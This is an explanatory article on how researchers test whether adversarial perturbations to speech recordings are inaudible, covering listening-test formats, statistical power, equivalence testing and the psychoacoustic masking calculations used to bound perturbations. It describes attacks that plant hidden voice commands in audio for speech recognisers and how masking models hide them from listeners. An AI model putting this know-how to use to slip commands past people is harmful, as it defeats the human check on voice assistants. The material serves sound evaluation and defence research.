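# Verifying that adversarial changes to audio cannot be heard: listeners, equipment and environments

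## What it means for a change to a sound to be imperceptible

An adversarial perturbation is a small signal added to a recording to make a machine-learning system misinterpret it. For instance, a speech recogniser may transcribe a command that nobody seems to have spoken. Whether such a signal is imperceptible, as papers often call it, depends on the listener's hearing and equipment. The same altered recording of a voice may sound just like the original to one person using laptop speakers, while another person using headphones hears a hiss behind the words.

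Playback equipment also affects the results of listening tests. In *Zero-Query Adversarial Attack on Black-box Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2024), participants listened to audio files that carried hidden voice commands. They recognised 22.63% of the commands through headphones, but only 3.68% through speakers, such as those of a MacBook Pro, even after a second hearing.

A digital recording is a list of numbers. Adding a perturbation δ to the original recording x, number by number, gives the altered recording x′ = x + δ. In *On the human evaluation of audio adversarial examples*, Vadillo and Santana (2020) used one-second spoken commands of 16,000 numbers each, so δ is also 16,000 numbers, most of them small. The perturbation works if the system f gives a different answer, f(x′) ≠ f(x). Vadillo and Santana consider imperceptibility a requirement for an attack, but acknowledge that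 researchers have not yet settled how to specify it.

Audibility matters to security researchers because a person within earshot may be the only other check on the machine. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, give the example of an attacker who opens a garage door through a home voice assistant without the owner's awareness. An owner who hears something strange can investigate. Defenders can therefore try to force attackers into changes that people notice, which is a more modest goal than stopping every attack. *Dompteur* (2021) relies on listeners' quality ratings to evaluate one such defence, and concludes that it does push attackers into the audible range. Headphone users in that study tended to give slightly higher quality ratings, so headphones do not simply make people harsher judges.

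### Level, threshold and masking

Decibels (dB) express a sound's level as a ratio to a reference. A level 10 dB above the reference means ten times the power, 20 dB means a hundred times, and 60 dB means a million times. For sound in air, the usual reference is a pressure of 20 micropascals, and levels relative to it are written as dB SPL (sound pressure level). According to Noba's *Hearing*, an online textbook module, 0 dB SPL is roughly the quietest sound people can perceive, and 120 dB SPL is dangerously loud.

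Engineers state the level of a digital audio file relative to the largest value its format can hold, so how loud the file sounds at the ear also depends on the amplifier, the loudspeaker or headphones, and the volume control. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency whose standards cover broadcasting, prescribes one way for a laboratory to relate digital level to sound pressure in its *Method for the subjective assessment of intermediate quality level of audio systems* (2015). The experimenter plays a signal 18 dB below the digital maximum and adjusts the amplifier until the level reaches 78 dBA, a sound pressure level weighted to imitate the ear's uneven sensitivity to different frequencies. On that setup, a perturbation 60 dB weaker than the test signal is about 18 dB at the ear. If a listener at home plays the same file with the volume 20 dB lower, the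 perturbation is about −2 dB, which is close to or below the limit of hearing.

Papers on adversarial audio often report the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), which doesn't depend on playback volume. The SNR is 10 log₁₀(P(x)/P(δ)), where P(x) is the power of the recording and P(δ) is the power of the perturbation. At an SNR of 40 dB, the recording has ten thousand times the power of the perturbation. Turning up the volume raises both equally, so the SNR stays at 40 dB even though a perturbation that was too faint to hear may now be audible. Chen and colleagues caution that the SNR reflects only how far the signal has changed, not how people perceive the result.

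The handbook chapter *Psychoacoustics* explains that the chance of detecting a sound in silence rises gradually with the sound's level. Researchers therefore define the limit of hearing in silence, called the threshold in quiet, as the level that a listener detects with some chosen probability, such as 75% in a two-choice task where guessing gives 50%. The threshold varies with frequency, and for most adults it climbs steeply above about 15 kHz. Published curves are averages over many young listeners with normal hearing. An individual's threshold can be as much as 20 dB above or below the average at a given frequency and still count as normal.

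The recording itself can hide a perturbation, because one sound can raise the level at which another becomes audible. This effect is called masking. It is strongest where the two sounds overlap in frequency, and low sounds mask high ones more readily than the reverse, particularly when the low sounds are loud. A perturbation may therefore be inaudible during a loud vowel but audible in the pause after it. Hearing models predict a masking threshold, which is the level a sound must exceed to be audible at a given frequency and moment.

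### Four claims under one word

A paper that calls a perturbation imperceptible may have evidence for any of these claims:

1. A listener who hears the altered recording beside the original cannot tell them apart.
2. A listener who hears only the altered recording finds nothing odd about it.
3. A listener cannot make out the hidden message, meaning the words that the machine reports.
4. A listener still understands the original words.

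If people cannot tell an altered recording from the original, it follows, or nearly follows, that the two sound equally normal and equally intelligible. But an altered recording can also sound as normal and intelligible as the original and still be distinguishable from it, as several results in published listening studies show.

In an online listening study in *SirenAttack* (2019), 200 native English speakers gave 92% of the altered clips the label of the original recording, compared with 93.5% correct for unaltered clips. They never chose the attack's target label. *SirenAttack* infers that the alterations have little impact on human perception. Yet 38.5% of the participants found the altered clips a little noisy, and another 10.5% found them noisy. The 92% is good evidence that people still understood the original words, but it does not show whether they heard the change.

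The gap is wider in *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* (2023), where 25 people, most of them in quiet surroundings, judged whether recordings were clean. They called the originals clean 82% of the time and four kinds of altered file clean 2% to 36% of the time, with the highest share for a version that took account of a hearing model. The same listeners could transcribe the original sentence in every version, and in the vast majority of cases they caught none of the hidden sentence. Because they judged even the unaltered recordings not clean nearly a fifth of the time, the share of altered files that listeners call "odd" means little without the same share for the originals.

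Even the very low recognition rate on speakers in *Zero-Query Adversarial Attack on Black-box Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* is compatible with nearly everyone noticing something. When participants chose among three labels for the altered files, 71.58% picked "noisy audio", 15.26% picked "audio with background speech", and only 13.16% picked "normal audio".

The survey in *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack* (2018) asked separately whether listeners noticed something abnormal and whether they understood the message. Twenty-five people heard each recording three times. After the first hearing they said whether they had noticed anything abnormal, after the second whether they had heard any words, and after the third which of eight phrases they believed it contained. For five of the six recordings, only one or two people chose the right phrase, fewer than the three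 or so expected from guessing. This strongly supports the claim that the message was unintelligible. However, the paper concludes that the recordings "sound like mere noise and are almost unnoticeable to humans", and a change that people hear as noise is not imperceptible.

"Imperceptible" can mean that listeners do not notice a change when they hear the altered recording alone, or that they do not notice it even when they compare the recording with the original. These two claims are the hardest to keep separate because the word fits both. *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2019) tested both on the same attack. When listeners heard one recording at a time, they did not judge the altered ones any noisier than the clean ones. When they heard an altered recording together with its original, they preferred the original 66% of the time,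 where indifference would give 50%. When the alternative was instead a file from an older, noisier attack, listeners chose the original 82% of the time and the newer altered version 83% of the time, so the difference between those two appeared only when listeners compared them directly.

### A definition that covers listening conditions

*On the Exploitability of Audio Machine Learning Pipelines to Surreptitious Adversarial Examples* (Travers, Licollari and colleagues, 2021) defines an altered sample as imperceptible if and only if people cannot distinguish it from the benign sample it came from "across a variety of listening conditions". This definition fits the ordinary sense of the word. A listening condition here is one combination of equipment, volume, room and background noise.

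Under this definition, a changed file must sound the same as its particular original, so a file that merely sounds unremarkable does not qualify. Travers and colleagues use a weaker term, "plausible", for a file that a trained listener would accept as coming from an ordinary source. The definition also refers to human perception in general, not just that of a study's participants. Because of the conditions in parentheses, a recording that passes on laptop speakers but hisses on headphones is not imperceptible. It is indistinguishable from the original on those speakers, for that listener, which is a valid but narrower finding. Travers and colleagues report that in their own listening, volume and concentration affected whether they could perceive a perturbation, even on fixed equipment. They consider imperceptibility hard, if not impossible, to prove.

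### Formats of listening test

Researchers who test adversarial audio on listeners have mostly borrowed their methods from psychology and audio engineering. These methods differ in what the listener can compare the audio with, and this largely determines which claim a result can support.

| Format | What the listener does | What the result can address |
|---|---|---|
| ABX test | Hears A, B and then X, and says which of the two X is | Whether the change is detectable beside the original |
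| Two-choice comparison | Hears the original and the altered version in random order, and picks out the altered one | Whether the change is detectable beside the original |
| Same-or-different test | Hears two sounds and says whether they are the same | Whether the change is detectable beside the original |
| Single-file judgement | Hears one file and classifies it, or writes down the words | Whether the file alone sounds odd; with transcription, whether the hidden message or the original words come through |
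| Opinion score | Rates the quality of one file from 1 to 5 | Roughly, whether the file alone sounds bad |
| MUSHRA | Rates several versions from 0 to 100 against a reference | How serious a plainly audible difference is |

In an ABX test, X is a random repeat of A or B, so guessing gives a detection rate of 50%. A listener who is guessing will get at least 12 of 16 trials right less than 5% of the time. A score of 11 would not meet that threshold.

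In the two-choice comparison, the listener hears only two sounds and knows that exactly one contains the change. Düvel and Kopiez (2022), in *The paired A–Not A design within signal detection theory*, compare this format with judging files one at a time. Listeners cannot overuse the answer "altered", although they may favour whichever sound comes first, and the format has slightly more statistical power. Some studies, including the one behind the 66% result above, ask which version sounds better instead of which one is altered. This is a less strict test of detection because a person can hear a difference and not mind it.

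Speech scientists call the same-or-different test an AX task, and *Examining the Relationship Between Speech Perception, Production Distinctness, and Production Variability* contrasts it with tasks in which listeners name the sound they hear. In an AX task, listeners who are unsure can fall back on "same". In *Near-Merger and Contextual Sensitivity in the Perception of /n-l/ in Sichuan Mandarin*, for sounds with the vowel i, listeners answered "different" to only 36.5% of the pairs that differed and 22% of the identical pairs. This suggests that they had a modest ability to hear the difference and a strong bias towards "same". Without the identical pairs, an experimenter cannot tell whether listeners answer "same" because they hear no difference or because they favour that answer when unsure.

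Single-file judgement is open to a similar bias, which Düvel and Kopiez call criterion bias. When the task is difficult, a listener may call most files clean or most files noisy. Experimenters can measure this bias by including unaltered originals. The format has the advantage of being closer to ordinary life, where people, including owners of voice assistants, normally hear one version of a recording and have no clean copy to compare it with. It is therefore the better test of whether a bystander would become suspicious, but it cannot show that a change is undetectable.

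Opinion scores average listeners' ratings of quality. According to the software company Fora Soft, the standard for speech is the ITU's P.800, which experimenters run in a laboratory or, under P.808, with crowdsourced listeners. Two files can earn the same average and still sound different.

MUSHRA, short for "multiple stimuli with hidden reference and anchor", is more elaborate. The listener can switch between a labelled reference and a set of unlabelled versions. These include a hidden copy of the reference and at least two "anchors", one a copy of the original without the frequencies above 3.5 kHz and the other without those above 7 kHz. Listeners who rate the hidden reference below 90 on more than 15% of the items are excluded from the analysis. These measures make the grading reliable, but the ITU designed the method for medium and large impairments. Scores should ideally fall between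 20 and 80, and if most of them fall between 80 and 100 the results may be invalid. A barely audible perturbation would score in that upper range. Vadillo and Santana make this point in a footnote to their account of an attack study that used MUSHRA. In that study the altered files scored considerably lower than the clean audio, which shows that people heard the change, but a high score would not have shown that the change was inaudible.

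The ITU has a separate standard for barely audible differences, *Methods for the subjective assessment of small impairments in audio systems* (2015), which calls for expert listeners and a training phase. In each trial, sound A is the known original, and B and C are the original again and the altered version, in an order the listener does not know. The listener grades both B and C against A on a scale from 1.0 ("Very annoying") to 5.0 ("Imperceptible"). One of the two should always get a 5.0 because it is identical to A, and a listener who cannot reliably tell which one is the original has not detected the change.

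## Why one listening experiment cannot establish imperceptibility

Travers and colleagues doubt that anyone can prove a perturbation imperceptible, because the experiment would have to cover differences in listeners' training and hearing sensitivity, as well as in equipment, volume, background noise and other factors. Experiments often test only a few dozen people, who use whatever equipment they own.

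A change to audio is imperceptible if every listener's detection rate is at the chance level of 50% in every listening condition. A listening test estimates only the average detection rate over the listeners and conditions that the researchers chose. One listener who reliably scores above 50% in one condition refutes the claim of imperceptibility, but scores near 50% cannot prove it, because other listeners or conditions might have given a different result.

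Travers and colleagues base their argument on this gap between the sample and the claim. A small test also often cannot settle the question statistically, even for the condition the researchers tested.

### How often researchers miss a difference that people hear

Suppose that listeners' true success rate in one condition is 55%, as it would be if they heard the change on one trial in ten and guessed on the rest. Researchers run 200 two-choice trials and use the customary two-sided test at the 5% level. They report a difference only if listeners give at least 115 or at most 85 correct answers, because guessing would produce a score that far from 100 less than 5% of the time.

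Listeners whose true rate of correct answers is 55% get 110 of 200 trials right on average, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.55 × 0.45), or about 7. They reach the 115 needed for significance only about 26% of the time. So roughly three times in four, the researchers would report no significant difference for a change that people can sometimes hear.

The number of trials that gives an 80% chance of a significant result is approximately

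n = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5)]²

where 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% chance. For p = 0.55 this gives about 780 trials. For p = 0.60 it gives about 190, and for p = 0.52 about 4,900. The distance from 50% enters as a square, so halving it roughly quadruples the work.

Few tests come near these numbers. Vadillo and Santana called the changes to their loudest recordings indistinguishable after 36 trials, with 55.6% correct and a confidence interval from 38% to 72%. *Hearing's Blind Spots* (2026) is more careful but even smaller. Its author was the only listener in an ABX pilot on synthetic speech, with six trials at each of five strengths of alteration. Even five correct answers out of six are weak evidence, since a guesser does at least that well 11% of the time. The author got five right at the mildest alteration and one right at a stronger one, which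 looks like luck. The author also identified all six control samples, so the author's hearing and equipment were good enough to reveal some damage. Even so, the paper states that the results "do not support population-level transparency claims", where "transparency" is the engineers' term for the absence of an audible difference.

The formula also assumes that trials are independent, which they seldom are in practice. Researchers play the same few clips to a small group instead of recruiting 780 people for one trial each. Schwarzer, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?*, ran an ABX test on perturbations that made noise-removal software produce gibberish. Fifteen audio and multimedia researchers each judged the same 12 pairs of five-second clips, and they were right in 59% of the 180 judgements. If those were independent guesses,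 a score that high would occur only about 1% of the time.

But if one clip has an audible flaw, all fifteen people will tend to get it right, and their answers are closer to one piece of evidence than to fifteen. Schwarzer and colleagues therefore used a two-way bootstrap, which repeatedly redraws both the listeners and the clips to measure how much the average varies. The lower 95% bound was 47.8%, which is below 50%, so they did not reject the hypothesis that listeners were guessing. They describe the perturbations as "generally imperceptible", with some variation between participants and samples.

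The bootstrap is the right method, but the conclusion does not follow from it. The best estimate is still 59%, and if the uncertainty is roughly symmetric around that figure, the data are also compatible with a detection rate of 70%. Schwarzer and colleagues acknowledge that a less conservative test might have found significance, and they call their result preliminary support. A conservative test reduces the risk of reporting an effect that isn't there, but it favours the claim when researchers hope to find no effect.

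### What an average can conceal

An average near 59% could come from a few bad recordings or from a fifth of the listeners hearing every change. If everyone heard the change in two of the 12 clips and guessed on the rest, the average would be 58.3%. If three of the 15 listeners heard every change and the others guessed, it would be 60%.

If one of 32 listeners always hears the change and the other 31 guess, the average detection rate is (1 + 31 × 0.5) / 32, or 51.6%. With 16 trials each, the group can expect 264 correct answers out of 512, compared with 256 if everyone guessed. Such a total typically varies by about 11 in either direction by chance, so a test on the pooled answers would usually miss the listener who hears the change perfectly. The individual scores would reveal that listener, because a guesser gets all 16 trials right only once in 65,536 attempts on average.

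Individual scores can also mislead. A listener who is only guessing gets at least 12 of 16 trials right, the usual threshold, nearly 4% of the time, so in a group of 32 guessers there is about a 71% chance that at least one passes. Researchers can deal with this by retesting anyone who passes, provided they fix the number of new trials beforehand. Sixteen trials are also too few to detect real ability reliably. A listener with a true detection rate of 70% reaches 12 only about 45% of the time.

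Suppose, generously, that each individual test is infallible and that none of the 32 listeners hears the change. If a share q of the population can hear it and the listeners were drawn at random, the chance that the sample includes none of those people is (1 − q)³². That chance is 5% when q is 1 − 0.05^(1/32), or 8.9%, so a perfect null result from 32 people is compatible with about 9% of the population hearing the change. A larger sample lowers this limit but cannot bring it to zero. Getting it below 1% takes 299 listeners, the smallest n for which 0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, and 1% of a million voice assistant owners is still 10,000 people.

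### Multiplying by conditions

These figures all cover a single condition. A modest test of the variety Travers and colleagues have in mind might include five groups of listeners (say, children, young adults, older adults, people with hearing loss and trained audio engineers), four playback devices, four volumes and four rooms with different background noise. That makes 5 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 320 combinations. Researchers would need 780 trials for each combination, or 249,600 in total. If a trial takes 20 seconds, that is nearly 1,400 hours of listening for one altered recording.

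Even that total is too low. With 320 tests at the 5% level, about 16 would come out significant even if every listener were guessing. The simplest correction divides the 5% by 320, which raises the requirement to about 2,130 trials per combination and roughly 680,000 in all. Showing that no more than 1% of people in each group hear the change is no easier, since it takes 299 listeners in each of five groups, or 1,495 people. Each person would do 1,024 trials if they did 16 for each of the 64 combinations of device, volume and room.

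Fitting a statistical model to all 320 combinations together would take far fewer trials than analysing each separately, but it would rule out in advance the cases that matter most here, such as a perturbation that people can hear only through headphones at high volume in a quiet room. One could assume, for instance, that turning up the volume has the same effect on every device, so that each trial provides evidence about several combinations.

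### "Not significantly different" does not mean "the same"

Researchers in many fields treat a non-significant result as evidence of no effect. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found the words "no effect" in 108 articles in one psychology journal, and almost all of them based the claim on a non-significant result. This inference is wrong because the test only measures how surprising the data would be if the effect were zero, and data from a small experiment are rarely surprising under any assumption. Lakens adds that no statistical test can support the hypothesis that an effect is exactly zero.

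An equivalence test can support a more modest claim. Researchers state in advance the smallest effect that would matter to them, then check whether the data rule out effects of that size or larger. The method comes from drug research, where the aim may be to show that a cheaper drug works as well as an existing one. In a listening test, the researchers would name a tolerated detection rate, such as 55%. They would start by assuming that listeners detect the change at least 55% of the time, and anyone claiming that the change is inaudible would need enough evidence to reject that assumption.

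If listeners give 104 correct answers out of 200, or 52%, the result is not significantly different from guessing on an ordinary significance test. The upper end of the one-sided 95% confidence interval is 57.8%, so the researchers can rule out a detection rate of 60% but not one of 55%. If they had chosen 55% in advance as the rate to rule out, they would have to report the test as inconclusive.

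The number of trials needed depends heavily on the tolerated detection rate. The figures below assume that listeners are guessing, that trials are independent, and that the researchers want an 80% chance of concluding that the detection rate is below this limit.

| Tolerated detection rate | Trials needed in one condition |
|---|---|
| 60% | about 150 |
| 55% | about 610 |
| 52% | about 3,860 |
| 51% | about 15,450 |

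These tests are one-sided. A listener who is reliably wrong can also hear a difference but is mislabelling it, so a stricter test requires the rate of correct answers to lie between 45% and 55%, which takes about 850 trials.

Researchers have to choose the limit by judgement, because statistics cannot determine it. Where theory and practice give no guidance, Lakens suggests using the smallest effect that the researchers have the resources to detect. This seems a poor rule for adversarial audio, since a team with few listeners could then tolerate a high detection rate. It would be better to base the limit on how often the owner of a voice assistant could be allowed to notice something, given how many times the recording might be played.

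An average under 55% is also possible when nearly one listener in ten hears the change every time and the rest guess. An equivalence claim about listeners therefore needs to specify both a share of listeners and a detection rate, for instance that fewer than 5% of listeners can detect the change more than 70% of the time. The claim still applies only to the condition the researchers tested.

### A precedent: high-resolution audio

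Audio engineers have long argued over whether people can hear the difference between compact discs and high-resolution formats, which is near the limit of hearing. A compact disc stores 44,100 samples per second at 16 bits each, which many engineers consider enough for everything people can hear. High-resolution formats use more samples per second, more bits per sample, or both. Blind tests have addressed the question since at least 1980, and many found no evidence that people can hear the difference.

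*A Meta-Analysis of High Resolution Audio Perceptual Evaluation* (Reiss, 2016) combined 18 experiments with more than 400 participants. Listeners were right in 6,736 of 12,645 trials, or 53.3%. When Reiss averaged over participants in the 17 experiments that allowed it, the pooled rate was 52.7%, with a confidence interval from 51.0% to 54.4%. Guessing is unlikely to explain either figure.

Most of the experiments could not have shown this alone. By Reiss's recalculation, ten of the 18 did not beat guessing at the 5% level. By the formula given earlier, detecting a true rate of 53.3% correct answers takes about 1,830 trials, and only two of the 18 experiments had that many. Small numbers of trials per listener made matters worse. With ten trials, a listener needs nine correct answers to reach the 5% level, and someone whose true rate of correct answers is 70% does that only about 15% of the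 time. Reiss points out that when no individual reaches significance in such a test, this is much weaker evidence of inaudibility than it looks.

Some experiments may also have contained effects that cancelled out. In one, three of 16 participants consistently picked the wrong version, which suggests they heard a difference but misjudged which version was which. Reiss suspects similar cancellation in other experiments, where listeners did better than guessing in some conditions and worse in others, and the overall average was near 50%.

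Training made the largest difference. In some experiments, participants learned what to listen for, heard examples and got feedback on practice trials. These participants were much better at telling the formats apart, and the results were consistent across experiments. Scientific American's *Human Ears Can Hear Better-Than-CD Quality (Just Barely)* reports that trained listeners could tell the formats apart 60% of the time. An experimenter who recruited only untrained people could therefore have run a competent test, found no effect, and wrongly concluded that people cannot hear the difference.

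The meta-analysis itself should be read with caution. Nobody assigned participants at random to trained and untrained experiments, and several of the experiments with training also used longer excerpts, which may have helped. Small studies that found nothing may have gone unpublished, although most of the signs of this disappear when Reiss separates the experiments with and without training. According to Stereophile's *Hi-Rez Audio Distinguished in Blind Testing*, some critics thought that the studies were cherry-picked and the evidence weak. None of the 18 experiments used headphones. The extra content in high-resolution audio also lies largely above the range of human hearing, whereas an adversarial perturbation may lie well inside it, so the percentages do not apply to adversarial audio. A single null result is still weak evidence, even if the critics are right about high-resolution audio,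 because that weakness follows from the arithmetic of small experiments.

### Would one sufficiently demanding test be enough?

A good reply to Travers and colleagues is that all science generalises from samples. Chemists establish the boiling point of pure water by measuring a few flasks, and requiring experiments on every case would rule out most of what people know. If listening tests cannot establish imperceptibility because they omit some listeners and rooms, the same objection seems to apply to all of science.

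A chemist can generalise from one flask of pure water because other flasks are like it in the respects that affect boiling. Ears, rooms and loudspeakers differ in the respects that affect audibility. Pollsters handle similarly mixed populations by drawing people at random, and in principle researchers could do the same with listening. If they drew 299 combinations of a person and a real listening situation at random, and nobody heard the change in any of them, they could conclude with 95% confidence that people would hear it in fewer than 1% of such situations. That would be a respectable scientific finding, and it would take far fewer tests than a grid of listeners, equipment and rooms. But it would show only that people rarely hear the change, and the definition of imperceptibility requires that they never do. Researchers also have no list of listening situations to draw from, and volunteers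 from one laboratory, on their own headphones, are not a random sample.

The reply is much stronger if the researchers look for the most revealing condition instead of typical ones. Suppose there is a condition c* in which every listener ℓ does at least as well as in any other, so that p(ℓ, c) ≤ p(ℓ, c*) for all c. Then a low detection rate in c* implies that the same listeners would do no better in any other condition, without further tests.

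The ITU's standard for small impairments follows much the same strategy. Besides expert listeners, it calls for a very quiet room, nearly instantaneous switching between versions, and "critical" material, meaning recordings that put the most strain on the system under test. These conditions are meant to reveal problems that the public might otherwise discover only after long use. Before a null result can be believed, the standard also requires experimenters to show that the test was sensitive enough, if necessary by mixing in flaws that experts are known to detect and non-experts are not. If any listener misses these flaws, the null result is not evidence that the versions sound the same, and the experimenters must replace the listeners who failed and run the test again. Few studies of adversarial audio would meet this requirement. Schwarzer and colleagues did include two control pairs, but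 the degradation in them was clearly audible, so they could catch inattentive listeners without showing that the test was sensitive to faint changes.

For background noise, c* almost exists. Noise adds masking, so a quiet room should be the most revealing for almost any perturbation. The case for a single most revealing setting is weaker for the other factors.

Turning up the volume can make a faint perturbation audible in a pause, but it also strengthens the masking by low sounds, so a perturbation at frequencies above a deep voice may become harder to hear. The ITU notes that listeners prefer different levels and that it does not know whether this affects the audibility of some flaws. According to its standard, some flaws are clearer through headphones and others through loudspeakers, and it recommends preliminary tests to find out which to use. A loudspeaker with weak bass can also make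 a perturbation audible by failing to reproduce the sound that masked it.

Listeners also differ in their sensitivity to particular flaws, and the ITU warns that a person may be expert enough for one experiment but not for another. It adds that, in principle, a result is "only valid for precisely that group of expert listeners" who took part.

The timing of the test is also in dispute. The ITU recommends rapid switching because memory for sound fades quickly, and Schwarzer and colleagues shortened their clips from ten seconds to five after pilot listeners found the longer ones hard to compare. Yet in Reiss's meta-analysis, the rate of correct answers was 57% in experiments with long excerpts or long pauses (30 seconds or more), against 52% in those with short ones. Many of the experiments with long excerpts or pauses also trained their listeners, so the comparison is only suggestive, but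 it leaves open which procedure is more sensitive.

No single listening condition is the most revealing for every perturbation. A given listener will hear a given perturbation best in some condition, but the researchers have to find it. One way is to let listeners adjust the volume and switch between headphones and loudspeakers until they think they hear a difference, then run the blind trials at the settings they chose. The ITU points out that when listeners switch freely, the experimenters cannot tell which device made a flaw audible. This matters little if the experimenters only want to know whether anybody can hear the change at all.

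The worst-case approach also shrinks the grid to 16 combinations of device and volume if the researchers keep only the quiet room and the trained listeners. At 780 trials per combination, they would need 12,480 trials. That is about as many as Reiss collected from 18 experiments, and a determined group of laboratories could run them. The result would be a limit on how well those listeners detect the change in one recording. To extend that limit to everyone else, the researchers would have to assume that people with trained and sensitive hearing notice whatever others notice. To extend it to volumes and loudspeakers between those tested, they would need a theory of masking that predicts which settings make a given sound audible.

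## What models of hearing predict, and what they assume

No listening test can cover every volume and loudspeaker, but a hearing model can predict the masking threshold, the level below which an added sound should be inaudible, for untested settings. Engineers developed these models for audio compression. An MP3 encoder saves space by storing sound less precisely, which adds noise, and uses a hearing model to keep that noise below the masking threshold. Researchers studying adversarial audio have used the same calculation to limit the strength of a perturbation. Painter and Spanias (2000), in *Perceptual Coding of Digital Audio*, a standard review of the field, caution that high-precision engineering models for high-fidelity audio do not exist, so encoders rely on a generalised model of the ear.

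### From a recording to a masking threshold

Qin, Carlini and colleagues give a full version of the calculation in the appendix to *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*. Their version closely follows a model from MPEG-1, the family of standards that includes MP3.

The first step is to cut the recording into short overlapping windows and measure the power at each frequency in each window. Qin and colleagues use windows of 2,048 samples and start a new one every 512 samples. At their sampling rate of 16,000 samples per second, each window lasts 128 milliseconds and a new one starts every 32 milliseconds. Each window gives the power at 1,025 frequencies, spaced about 7.8 Hz apart from 0 to 8,000 Hz.

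These powers are relative, because a file has no loudness until someone plays it. Qin and colleagues therefore shift all the levels so that the loudest component is at 96 dB, and treat the results as sound pressure levels, so a component 50 dB weaker than the loudest counts as 46 dB SPL. They shift the perturbation's levels by the same amount.

The second step is to find the maskers, the components strong enough to hide others. Wu and Rajan (2022), in *Catch Me If You Can*, give the everyday example of a television that drowns out the crickets outside. In the calculation, a component is a masker if it meets three conditions:

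1. It is at least as strong as the components on either side of it.
2. It is at or above the threshold in quiet.
3. It is the strongest component within half a Bark.

The Bark is a unit of frequency based on the ear. The inner ear works like a bank of overlapping filters, and one Bark is the width of one filter, known as a critical band. According to Painter and Spanias, a critical band is about 100 Hz wide at low frequencies and about a fifth of its centre frequency above 500 Hz. For a frequency f in kilohertz, the position on the Bark scale is

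b = 13 arctan(0.76 f) + 3.5 arctan((f / 7.5)²)

which puts 1 kHz at about 8.5 Bark. Qin and colleagues then add the power of the two neighbouring components to each masker.

In the third step, each masker's effect spreads over nearby frequencies. A masker with level L at position b hides sounds at its own frequency up to a level of

L − 6.025 − 0.275 b

so a 70 dB masker at 1 kHz hides sounds there up to 61.6 dB. Below the masker's frequency, this limit falls by 27 dB per Bark. Above it, the limit falls by 27 − 0.37 (L − 40) dB per Bark if L is over 40 dB, and by 27 dB per Bark otherwise. The table shows the result for a single masker at 1 kHz.

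| Frequency of the added sound | Limit with a 70 dB masker | Limit with a 90 dB masker |
|---|---|---|
| 850 Hz (1 Bark below) | 34.6 dB | 54.6 dB |
| 1,000 Hz | 61.6 dB | 81.6 dB |
| 1,165 Hz (1 Bark above) | 45.7 dB | 73.1 dB |
| 1,355 Hz (2 Bark above) | 29.8 dB | 64.6 dB |

Making the masker 20 dB louder raises the limit by 20 dB at and below the masker's frequency, but by almost 35 dB two Bark above it. Painter and Spanias explain that this larger rise reflects experiments in which the ear separated frequencies less sharply at high levels.

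The fourth step brings in the threshold in quiet, which applies even where there is no masker. The standard approximation, with f again in kilohertz and the result in dB SPL, is

A(f) = 3.64 / f^0.8 + 0.001 f⁴ − 6.5 e^(−0.6 (f − 3.3)²)

At 1 kHz the three terms are 3.64, 0.001 and −0.27, which add up to about 3.4 dB. At 4 kHz they are 1.20, 0.26 and −4.84, which add up to about −3.4 dB. The first term raises the threshold at low frequencies (to about 23 dB at 100 Hz), the second raises it steeply at the top of the range (to about 51 dB at 15 kHz), and the third lowers it between 3 and 4 kHz, where hearing is most sensitive. In *Terhardt article*, a message to a mailing list on hearing, Beauchamp (2014) notes that a textbook credits the formula to Terhardt's 1979 paper *Calculating Virtual Pitch*, and asks whether anyone has checked it.

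The last step combines everything. If T₁, T₂ and so on are the limits that the separate maskers set at some frequency, the masking threshold there is

θ = 10 log₁₀(10^(A/10) + 10^(T₁/10) + 10^(T₂/10) + …)

The formula converts decibels to power, adds the powers and converts back. If two maskers would each hide a sound of up to 40 dB, together they hide one of up to 43 dB. Without maskers, only the first term remains, so θ equals the threshold in quiet.

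### How researchers use the threshold as a limit

Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*, took their thresholds from the MP3 model, with the loudest component at 95 dB. The difference between the altered and original recordings was meant to stay at or below the threshold at every time and frequency, but they added a tolerance that let it exceed the threshold by a chosen number of decibels. They tested tolerances from 0 to 50 dB and considered 20 dB a good compromise. That setting permits some sounds that the model predicts people can hear.

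With the tolerance set to zero, parts of the perturbation were still above the threshold, because changing one frequency also changes its neighbours. Schönherr and colleagues averaged the excess over all times and frequencies. For speech, the average was about 3 dB at zero tolerance and about 5.5 dB at a tolerance of 20 dB.

Qin and colleagues used a penalty instead of a fixed limit. For each window, the penalty is the average over all components of max(perturbation level − θ, 0), which is zero only if no component exceeds the threshold. They balanced the penalty against the perturbation's effect on the machine, so it did not have to reach zero. The average can also be small when one component is far over the threshold, because a component 20 dB over adds only 20/1,025, or 0.02 dB, to the average for its window. *E2E-VGuard* (2025), which alters recordings to protect voices from speech-synthesis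 systems, uses the same kind of average.

Later researchers have set limits both above and below the original masking thresholds. *Are Modern Speech Enhancement Systems Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks?* (2025) allows perturbations to exceed the threshold by 0, 10, 20 or 40 dB. Schwarzer and colleagues lowered the thresholds by 12 dB in most of their experiments, and by 16 dB for the clips in their ABX test, because listeners in earlier studies could still hear perturbations made with the original thresholds. Two papers that both report using a masking threshold can therefore set limits as much as 56 dB apart relative to it, a factor of about 400,000 in power.

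Some papers present a model's prediction as if it were a finding about listeners. Wu and Rajan write that their altered recordings have "no human audible difference" because the model keeps the changes below the threshold of perception. That conclusion is only as reliable as the model's assumptions, several of which are doubtful.

### What the calculation assumes

Stuart (1991) points out in *Psychoacoustic Models for Evaluating Errors in Audio Systems* that the formula for the threshold in quiet describes an average, and that about half of people with normal hearing can detect sounds below it. The masking rules also use the same numbers for everyone, although people differ in how far a sound must stand out from a masker before they notice it.

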